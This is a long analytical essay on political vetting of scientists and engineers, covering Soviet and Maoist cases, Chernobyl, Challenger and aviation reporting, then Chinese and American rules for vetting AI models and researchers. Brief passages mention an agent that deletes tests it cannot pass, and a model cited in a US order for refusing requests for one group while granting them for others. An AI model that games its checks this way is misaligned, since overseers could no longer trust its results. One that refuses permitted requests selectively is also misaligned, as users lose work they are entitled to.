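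The hydrogen bomb test of June 1967 is also weaker evidence than its date suggests, because Chinese physicists had worked out the basic design in late 1965, before the Cultural Revolution started. The damage also came later, when the universities reopened and chose students on political criteria from among workers, peasants and soldiers. These students often had only a junior high school education, and many needed retraining after they graduated. Training also suffered in Nazi Germany. Gordin and colleagues consider this the regime's greatest failure in science policy, though the war also killed many students. They point out that army officers and engineers, not Nazi scientific institutions, created its rockets. A protected project can run for ten or fifteen years on people trained before the vetting began.

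### Academic freedom and patents in 157 countries

None of these cases shows what the same country would have built without vetting. A broader comparison might help, and *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) attempts one with data on 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. It measures innovation by patent applications and by how often later patents cite them. It measures academic freedom with an index from 0 to 1, for which more than 2,000 experts rated such things as universities' independence and scholars' freedom to choose research topics.

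The main analysis uses 12,392 observations, each covering one country in one year, and controls for permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes over time. A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom is associated with 41 percent more patent applications two years later and 29 percent more citations after five years. One standard deviation is about 0.32 on the index, or three quarters of the fall in Turkey's score between 2011 and 2021.

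A correlation like this could arise without freedom causing innovation. A war or coup can reduce both, and a growing economy can raise both. To address this, Audretsch and colleagues use instrumental variables. They predict academic freedom from something else, then use only the predicted part. One instrument is the country's level of democracy five years earlier. This works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom, but democracy may also bring secure property rights, better courts or more open trade. They acknowledge that research on this point is divided. Their other instrument is academic freedom in earlier years, which doesn't help if a hidden cause of both freedom and innovation is also long-lasting.

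The result also depends on the choice of countries. Among the 25 countries with the most patents, the estimated increase is 115 percent. Among the 82 countries outside the top 75, more freedom goes with about 5 percent fewer patents, and that estimate is three standard errors below zero. Many of those countries had almost no patents, and the main analysis records missing patent data as zero. The university's press release, TUM (2024), makes stronger claims than the paper. It says that reverse causality is ruled out and that the result is confirmed even for countries with very few patents. The estimates contradict the second claim.

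Academic freedom and innovation probably tend to rise and fall together in countries that already innovate, but the size of any causal effect is very uncertain. The index also covers much more than political vetting, including police surveillance of campuses. Patents are an especially poor measure of innovation in exempted fields, because governments keep work such as warhead design secret. The relationship is also an average, and there are exceptions. The largest is China, which scores below 0.25 on the index but has become one of the world's leading AI powers.

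### What the exemptions left out

States spared the work they could see they needed. A bomb test gives an immediate result that a leader can understand without training. Harm to health and the environment is much harder for a leader to see, because it develops slowly and often affects people who have no access to him.

For example, the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, discharged radioactive waste from 1949 to 1956 into the Techa river, which villages downstream used for drinking water. Haste and secrecy were enough to cause this, and vetting was not the main reason. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also released radioactive material into a river and the air without telling the people nearby. Andrews describes a similar imbalance in Maoist China, where science served industrial growth and badly damaged the environment, but the drive for output could have caused most of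 that damage without vetting.

The ban on genetics is better evidence, because it was political and removed knowledge directly relevant to the danger. Hermann Muller, who worked in the Soviet Union for several years in the 1930s, had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies. Mayak's first reactor started up in June 1948. Two months later the government outlawed genetics, from which it could have learned what radiation might do to its workers' children.

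The atomic project made an exception even here. From 1947 the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who was serving a ten-year sentence, ran a department of radiation biology in a secret laboratory in the Urals. The state protected some health research when the weapons programme had a use for it. But the work was secret, so a doctor in a village on the Techa could not have read it.

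## Does pressure to show loyalty stop reports of failure?

A state can keep its able engineers without the people in charge learning what those engineers know. Two accidents in 1986 help show how much of this problem is political. On 28 January the American space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, and on 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. In both cases engineers had found the fault beforehand and described it in writing. The Soviet Union screened its managers for political reliability, but the shuttle's engineers faced no political test.

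### How a shutdown system could add power

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boils, the reaction speeds up and boils still more. The designers had calculated that the reaction would die out if all the water turned to steam, but in calculations from 1980 onwards it ran out of control instead.

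Operators controlled the reaction with about 200 neutron-absorbing rods, most of which they lowered from above into a core 7 metres high. A length of graphite hung beneath most of the rods. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod could slow it. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to push that water out and 18 seconds to go all the way in.

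This did little harm if enough other rods were already partly inserted. Operators tracked this with the reactivity margin, which measured roughly how many rods' worth of absorption the core contained. Research after the accident found that the emergency shutdown worked strongly with a margin of 30 rods, but only weakly for the first six seconds with 15, the permitted minimum. With a margin of seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. These figures come from a Soviet commission and appear in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), which revised an IAEA advisory group's first account of the disaster.

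On the night of the accident, the crew was testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and the crew had raised almost all the control rods to keep it running. As the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam. Then the shutdown signal sent the rods down together. The advisory group thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows what started the surge.

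### Who knew about the rods

INSAG-7 lists several warnings, all of which reached someone with the power to act.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | A fuel channel failed at Leningrad Unit 1 and released radioactivity | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect |
| May 1976 | A ministry commission set up after that accident asked for more work on the shutdown system, and a leading institute wanted a faster one | Nobody installed a faster system before 1986 |
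| 1982 | Fuel failed at Chernobyl Unit 1 | At most, very limited changes |
| Late 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl Unit 4 measured the rod effect | The chief designer wrote to the other plants, but no limits followed |

The effect looked small in 1983. According to a Soviet letter published in translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering all 24 emergency rods at Ignalina briefly added 0.03β of reactivity. A reactor with an excess of 1β can multiply its power many times within a second. Engineers had seen a slightly smaller effect at Chernobyl Units 3 and 4. But they were testing new reactors, and the effect depended heavily on how power was distributed in the core.

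Some people understood this. The RBMK's scientific manager wrote that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the plants to leave no more than 150 rods fully raised, but this advice was never added to their operating instructions. Following the advice would not have been enough, because it allowed a margin of only three to five rods. The advisory group's explanation is that many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

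The operators knew that they had to keep a margin of at least 15 rods. Regulators had added that rule after the Leningrad accident, but staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought it was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core, according to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International. They didn't know that breaking it could make the shutdown system raise the reactor's power. The margin was also hard to check because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes.

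### Secrecy or ideology?

Secrecy keeps facts from people who supposedly don't need them, whatever their politics, while political vetting makes it risky to state facts that conflict with the official line. The handling of the Leningrad accident looks like secrecy. The authorities didn't tell Soviet plant managers what really caused the accident, even though these managers were normally party members in good standing and so had passed the political tests.

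The rods are even weaker evidence against vetting. Physicists measured the effect and reported it, and their superiors agreed that it was dangerous. Nothing in INSAG-7 suggests that anyone called the physicists disloyal. The Soviet commission gives more ordinary reasons for the lack of action. The designers had built a system that reduced power gradually because sudden shutdowns would disrupt the electricity supply. The regulator was weak, and Soviet computers couldn't model the reactor properly. Vetting could have contributed indirectly, by making it harder for outsiders to criticise a state project, but the documents don't show that it did.

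Politics probably mattered more after the accident. Within six weeks, the designers announced changes that included keeping every full-length rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core to address the rod effect. Yet in August 1986 the Soviet delegation to an international meeting in Vienna blamed the operators and did not mention the rod effect. Soviet experts first acknowledged it at a conference in 1987. In 1992 the advisory group found that some of the rules the operators had supposedly broken, such as a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts, did not exist. It still criticised the operators severely for changing the test procedure on the spot. The delegation was defending the state's reputation, but the designers had their own to defend, and a company might have behaved the same way.

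### Challenger

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Cold stiffens rubber, so a cold ring may fail to seal a joint in time. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, warned in a memo that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company approved the launch, and all seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated, found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' objections.

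The pressure to overrule the engineers came from a launch schedule and an important customer, not from doubts about their patriotism. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers did not knowingly gamble with lives, but had come to see seal damage as normal because shuttles had so often returned safely with it. The Soviet designers made a similar mistake in believing that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

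The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four previous flights with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Their charts that night did not include this comparison, which might have been closer to proof than the professional judgement NASA heard.

The United States and the Soviet Union differed more in what followed the accidents. Engineers told the Rogers commission about the argument within weeks, and the commission published its findings in June 1986. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had testified, but reversed the decision after members of Congress objected. Two accidents can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that ordinary hierarchy can explain much of the failure to act on a warning, and that a closed political system makes that failure harder to uncover afterwards.

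### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

China offers a more direct test of political vetting. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party, then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. The party branded nearly half a million people as rightists, often for criticising its policy of compulsory grain purchases. A year later Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and industrial output rapidly.

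Local officials in China competed to report record crops, and the national harvest figure for 1958 was 88 percent too high. The state based its demands for grain on these reports. It took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest was 13 percent smaller. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes much of the difference between provinces to their leaders' ambition for promotion. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee ranked below full members and gained far greater privileges if promoted to full membership. In provinces led by alternate members, the rate of excess grain procurement was about 3 percent higher and the famine killed about 1.1 more people per thousand.

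These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review* published an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had tested the idea again by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. It found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the gap between all full and all alternate members. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so a comparison near the line depends on very few leaders. If Kung and Chen are right that officials were seeking promotion, that is a reason not to blame vetting alone, since an official who hopes for promotion may exaggerate even when nobody threatens him.

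*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) studies fear instead, using local histories that record the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties. It compares how counties changed once the Leap began, allowing for differences in population, rainfall, farm productivity and party membership. In a given year of the Leap, a relatively heavily purged county (226 victims) was 11 percentage points more likely than a relatively lightly purged one (55 victims) to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person, about subsistence level. Its death rate was about 8 percent higher.

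The evidence on reporting is weaker. He and Wu looked for claims of extraordinary crop yields in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. They estimate that the same difference in victims made a county only about two percentage points more likely to have such a claim printed in a given year, a result of borderline statistical significance. The result is somewhat clearer when they count victims per head of population. Because a newspaper prints only a selection of claims, this measure may miss most of the exaggeration in officials' private reports.

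Two of He and Wu's checks make the political explanation more convincing. Earlier campaigns against supposed counter-revolutionaries and corrupt officials had been violent too, but they were not about grain policy, and counties where they had been harsher did not suffer more in the famine. The Anti-Rightist Campaign also didn't lead to more turnover among county party secretaries. This suggests officials who kept their jobs changed their behaviour, though He and Wu can't measure turnover at lower levels.

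He and Wu's other main test compares counties on either side of a civil war front line. Counties that the Communists captured later had more purge victims in 1957 and more deaths in 1960. The estimated effect of the purge on deaths is almost nine times as large as in the main analysis, partly because it covers only the worst year of the famine. The difference could also mean that late capture affected the famine in ways other than through the purge, for example by leaving a county with less experienced officials. The direction of their result seems more reliable than its size.

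### Growth figures and night-time lights

Harvest figures went up through a chain of officials, each of whom could inflate them. Governments can also exaggerate the figures they give the outside world, but satellite data can help check these. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP growth with growth in the light that satellites record at night. The same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. The sample covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

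The method assumes that, without manipulation, the link between light and output would not depend on how democratic a country is. This could be wrong if autocracies tend to grow through industries that give off little light. In an earlier April 2018 draft, Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity did not explain the gap. The gap appeared in government spending and investment, which only the government can measure well, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. It was also absent in countries that had signed the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing data, although more honest governments may be more willing to sign.

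These patterns are hard to explain without manipulation, but the amount of exaggeration is uncertain. The earlier draft, with fewer years of data, put it at 15 to 30 percent in the most autocratic countries. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that the link between light and economic activity varies with the location and size of the area, and advises against applying a single conversion to poor, agricultural or dimly lit areas without further calibration. It studies local activity, so it gives reason for caution about Martinez's method but doesn't refute the national result.

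Researchers disagree most about China. Martinez's draft implies that the Chinese economy grew about 2.5-fold between 1992 and 2008, not 3.3-fold as officially reported. In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018) also used night lights, to weight various economic indicators, and got results consistent with growth above the official rate. They focused mainly on a supposed slump in late 2015, so both studies could be right about different years.

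Inflated GDP figures don't show that a government has deceived itself, because its leaders may know the true figures and publish false ones. Autocracy is also much broader than political vetting. The Soviet census of 1937, which the summary also mentions, is a better example of why officials might hide bad news from their own government. Stalin's government disliked the results and executed the officials in charge, which gave the next census takers an obvious reason to report numbers the government wanted.

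### Separating the report from the punishment

American aviation has dealt with a milder version of this problem. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

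In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations of aviation rules, invited pilots to report them. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report with questions before they return the part of the form that identifies the person and remove identifying details from the rest. The FAA pays for the system but sees only the anonymous version.

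Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Filing a report can also protect a pilot when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA normally waives the penalty if the pilot filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This record is good evidence that pilots trust the system, though some probably file mainly to get the waiver. It is weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents. American flying has become much safer since 1976, but cockpit warning equipment and training have also improved, and voluntary reports don't measure how often a problem occurs.

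In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and pilots, and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The protection may not explain the whole increase, because the duty to report was also new. But air traffic can't have become 60 times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had evidently been leaving many incidents unreported, even though Denmark was a democracy that did not test their politics.

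A vetting state could copy the forms more easily than the separation between the people who receive reports and the people who judge staff. In Morris's model, advisers hide faults because the official who hears a warning also judges their loyalty. If the body that receives reports answers to the same party or ministry as the body that vets staff, staff have much less reason to trust a promise of confidentiality. The Soviet Union did punish some failures to report, but such penalties won't do much to encourage reports if reporting brings a worse one.

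### How much of the silence is political?

No study gives a general figure for how much pressure to show loyalty suppresses reports of failure. He and Wu come closest. During the Great Leap Forward, an average county had about a 50 percent chance each year of being left with too little grain. Moving from a relatively light purge to a heavy one changed that chance by 11 percentage points, so even lightly purged counties often handed over too much. National quotas and ambition could account for much of this. But every official in China had seen what happened to the rightists, and comparing counties can't show the effect of a fear that all officials shared.

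The punishment in that case was also extreme. Rightists lost their jobs and often their freedom, and many later died. An oath or a political review of research grants would probably suppress far fewer fault reports, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

The effect also depends on whether the fault contradicts something the leadership has said. The Soviet party had no doctrine about control rods, so a Soviet physicist could report in 1983 that those in the RBMK reactor were dangerous. A Chinese county official who reported a poor harvest in 1958 was contradicting Mao, a year after the Chinese party had punished people for criticising its grain policy. Vetting therefore seems to explain little of the silence about ordinary technical faults, but a substantial part of the silence when a report would discredit a policy that the leader has made a test of loyalty.

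## How do China and the United States vet AI today?

China vets AI services before the public can use them. The United States vets only the models that federal agencies buy, so American companies can sell models with any political slant to everyone else. Both governments also screen people and research on political criteria, although a federal court suspended one of the American screens in September 2026.

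### Registration in China

China's 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold socialist values, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot. A laboratory can train and study a model without registering it, as long as the public can't use it.

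Chinese officials test models as part of registration. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was asking models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects or President Xi Jinping. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Even after registration, a company whose model produces illegal content must stop the output, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. If a company breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order changes or suspend its service. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, allow fines, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

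### The 31 risks

The 2023 measures are too general for an engineer to determine from them when a model is acceptable. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), supplies the details and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but one of its purposes is to support registration and testing, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

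The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
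| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Three of the 31 are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. Most of the rest could appear in any country's law. Two others in the first group, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, could be political or not, because officials decide what is false and what is illegal.

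The political items have a disproportionate influence because they also determine what data a model can learn from. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains any of the first 29 risks, the company can't use the source. For example, if 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles contained politically unacceptable material, the company couldn't use even the newspaper's football reports. The company checks each source again after collection and then filters everything it keeps. In a final manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96 percent must be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 percent must be clean.

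The standard lets companies use foreign data, a category that includes material from Hong Kong and Taiwan, but requires them to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, without specifying a ratio.

### Keywords, questions and pass marks

An appendix describes how to assess a service. The company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, with at least 50 for each risk in those two groups and at least 20 for each other risk.

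Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. This pass mark alone would not guarantee political conformity. A company could meet the minimum with 150 questions on the three plainly political risks, or 7.5 percent of a 2,000-question bank. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 75 of these. A model that failed all of them but made no other mistakes would still pass, with a score of about 92.5 percent.

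The refusal tests are harder to pass that way. One bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more. If a company again wrote only the minimum number of questions on the three political risks, a sample of 300 would include about 36 of them. A model that answered them all would fail, because it may answer only 15 of the 300.

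A company can't pass by blocking every political topic, because a second bank of at least 500 questions covers subjects the model should discuss, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so it has to distinguish ordinary questions about the political system from ones that invite forbidden content. The CAC can also ask its own questions, so passing the company's test doesn't guarantee approval.

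Much of the standard is ordinary consumer protection and computer security. Companies must let users opt out of training on what they type, within four clicks if the setting is in a menu. They must also get consent before training on personal information, back up their systems, audit their code and look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). These rules would be useful whatever the country's politics. However, the 31 risks concern what a model's output contains or how useful it is, and none covers an agent that deletes the tests it can't pass.

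Enforcement may be looser than it looks from the numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Party bodies and travel

China also vets people through institutions much older than its AI rules. By law, the president of a public university works under the leadership of its Communist Party committee. Party rules call for a branch in any organisation with at least three full party members, and private companies must provide the conditions the branch needs for its activities. In 2023 the party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national science policy.

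Communist Party committees and branches in China give the party a say in appointments and research priorities. A university's committee has formal authority over its president, while a branch in a private company may do little besides hold meetings. The existence of these bodies doesn't show how often the party uses them against AI researchers, and there seem to be no public figures on how many have lost a post or project for political reasons.

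Travel limits are better documented, although the evidence comes from news reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the entrepreneurs and researchers might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain them for leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports.

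These limits are mainly security measures, because they depend on what researchers know, not what they believe. They could still do some of the same damage as political vetting. A researcher who can't attend a conference abroad hears less about other people's results and has fewer chances to find a job elsewhere.

### The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government's best argument is that chatbots have become a mass medium. The standard's introduction describes generative AI as widely used and as creating many new risks, which make basic safety rules urgent. China already restricts what newspapers and websites may publish, so exempting chatbots would give companies an easy way around those restrictions. The rules also give companies some certainty. A developer can test its model before the regulator does, and researchers can work on an unreleased model without registering it.

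This is a reasonable case for having a published standard, but a much weaker one for the political items. The standard lists harming the national image as a risk and makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate answer about the famine of the Great Leap Forward might count as one. The government can reply that it values stability more than complete answers, but Chinese citizens have little opportunity to dispute that choice in an election or a newspaper.

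### What American agencies may buy

President Donald Trump signed the American order on "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first when answering factual questions, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order also forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

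That exception could matter a great deal because a vendor can satisfy the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A company might therefore be able to keep an instruction that officials dislike if it publishes the instruction, though officials could still object that the model was manipulating its answers.

The budget office issued guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas", which made the neutrality principle a little more neutral. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) The guidance sets no pass mark and no standard test. An agency must ask the vendor for four things:

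- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- instructions for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask a vendor about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. One such test gives a model paired questions on political topics to see whether it treats the two sides alike. The agency can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with a foreign government's rules, which could reveal adjustments made for the Chinese standard.

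National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) came out about eight weeks later and made the principles mandatory across the department.

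*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for examining existing contracts too lightly. These are fair objections if the aim is to find biased models. They also show how much the American approach differs from the Chinese one, in which a company has to prepare for thousands of questions and the regulator may ask more.

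### From a ban to "reasonable efforts"

The guidance left the contract wording to others. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in early 2026. A revised draft in June went into more detail about ideology. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the revised draft listed ways a developer might introduce forbidden content, such as choosing training data or writing system prompts. The draft would let the government run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and the government would have to reveal them only if it penalised a company for bias.

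Technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, criticized the draft GSA AI clause. Critics' complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause is much milder. It drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. If it ends a contract because the company broke the terms, the company may have to pay for removing the model, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

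The clause also has requirements unrelated to ideology, such as giving contractors seven days to tell the government about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording could change again.

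### The official vocabulary

The administration has also tried to change how federal agencies write about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change, and NIST was still working on the revision in the second half of 2026. The administration has renamed the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models and changed its priorities.

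One passage in the framework gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks throughout a system's life, which supports the administration's complaint about earlier bias. Some people defend this priority because a varied team may notice faults that a uniform one would miss, but it is also a political commitment that many engineers don't share. Deleting the passage would not stop anyone from testing whether a model works.

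Misinformation is different because it raises a technical question. Evaluators may need to measure how easily a model can be used to produce convincing falsehoods, even if they call it something else. NIST also remains interested in political content. The task list in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) includes research on whether Chinese models are aligned with Communist Party talking points, where "aligned" means agreeing with the party.

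Trump made a more literal attempt to control vocabulary on 29 September 2026, when he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By November NIST (2026) was inviting comments on a technical draft about attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that other agencies had not switched by December, even though Trump had called people who didn't use the term "the enemy".

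This is a small imposition compared with anything in the Soviet record, but it creates a practical problem. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. If every chatbot is a superintelligence, anyone writing a federal safety report needs another word for the kind of system that most worries researchers.

### Research grants

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research in computer science, began ending grants that didn't fit its new priorities. Two of its main targets were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and research on combating misinformation. The NSF argued that misinformation research could be used to restrict constitutionally protected speech.

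Government emails and messages released in 2026 show that people outside the agency chose some of the grants to terminate. In a message of 19 May 2025, Zachary Terrell, who worked at the NSF with the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote that the White House had just sent "a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". The records also suggest that Terrell used a list from the office of Florida's governor (FedScoop, *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, 2026).

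Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals the NSF funded. The White House later said Kratsios had been speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and described the terminations as a one-time review to carry out the president's order against DEI. FedScoop reported that the list was blacked out, so the message proves White House involvement but doesn't show which projects it affected.

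Misinformation research overlaps with AI research because it can include detecting generated images or studying how chatbots spread false claims. No published count seems to show how many of the ended grants involved AI, so it is impossible to tell whether AI research suffered a serious loss or lost only a few dozen peripheral projects.

The August 2025 order on grantmaking extends political review to new awards. Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and none may promote "anti-American values". Peer review continues but is only advisory, and the appointees who review awards must not routinely defer to it. Agencies must also write grant terms that let them end an award when it no longer serves their priorities. The rules proposed in May 2026 would strengthen the appointees' position.

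The effect on AI research is likely to be uneven. The administration's AI Action Plan called for more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on keeping AI systems under control. A proposal on either topic should pass political review easily. A proposal to study whether a hospital's model makes more mistakes with black patients would probably be harder to get approved, even though a hospital would want to know about such mistakes.

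### The hiring question

In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, added an essay question to job applications. It asked how candidates would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role", and told them to pick one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them.

Civil servants have to carry out lawful policies, including unwelcome ones, so an employer may reasonably ask whether an applicant is prepared to do so. That is the best defence of the question, but an applicant could give this assurance by promising to follow lawful instructions. Choosing a favourite executive order is closer to declaring political support. An engineer applying to test AI models could have written a relevant essay about an order on AI, but one who disagreed with all the president's orders would have had to pretend to support one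 or look for work elsewhere.

Labour unions sued in November 2025, and on 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole in Massachusetts suspended the question, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026). O'Toole found that the unions were likely to show that the government has no legitimate interest in asking about applicants' political beliefs. The suspension is not a final judgment and lasts until the court orders otherwise. Agencies had been able to use the question for more than a year before the suspension, and there seem to be no figures on how many applicants it deterred or how many answers affected a decision.

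### The American government's case and its critics

The administration presents these measures as the removal of political vetting. It says that developers trained models to serve DEI at the expense of accuracy, and that earlier officials built the same values into grants and guidance. Some evidence supports this account. Besides the image model that altered popes and Vikings, the order cites a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. The NIST framework did give DEI official priority. A government that buys a model for its own staff is also entitled to reject one that gives false answers.

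Critics on the left reply that the order has its own ideology. The order's description of DEI in AI includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study and disagree about these concepts, so a truthful answer may have to explain them. A developer who removed them to satisfy the second principle could violate the first.

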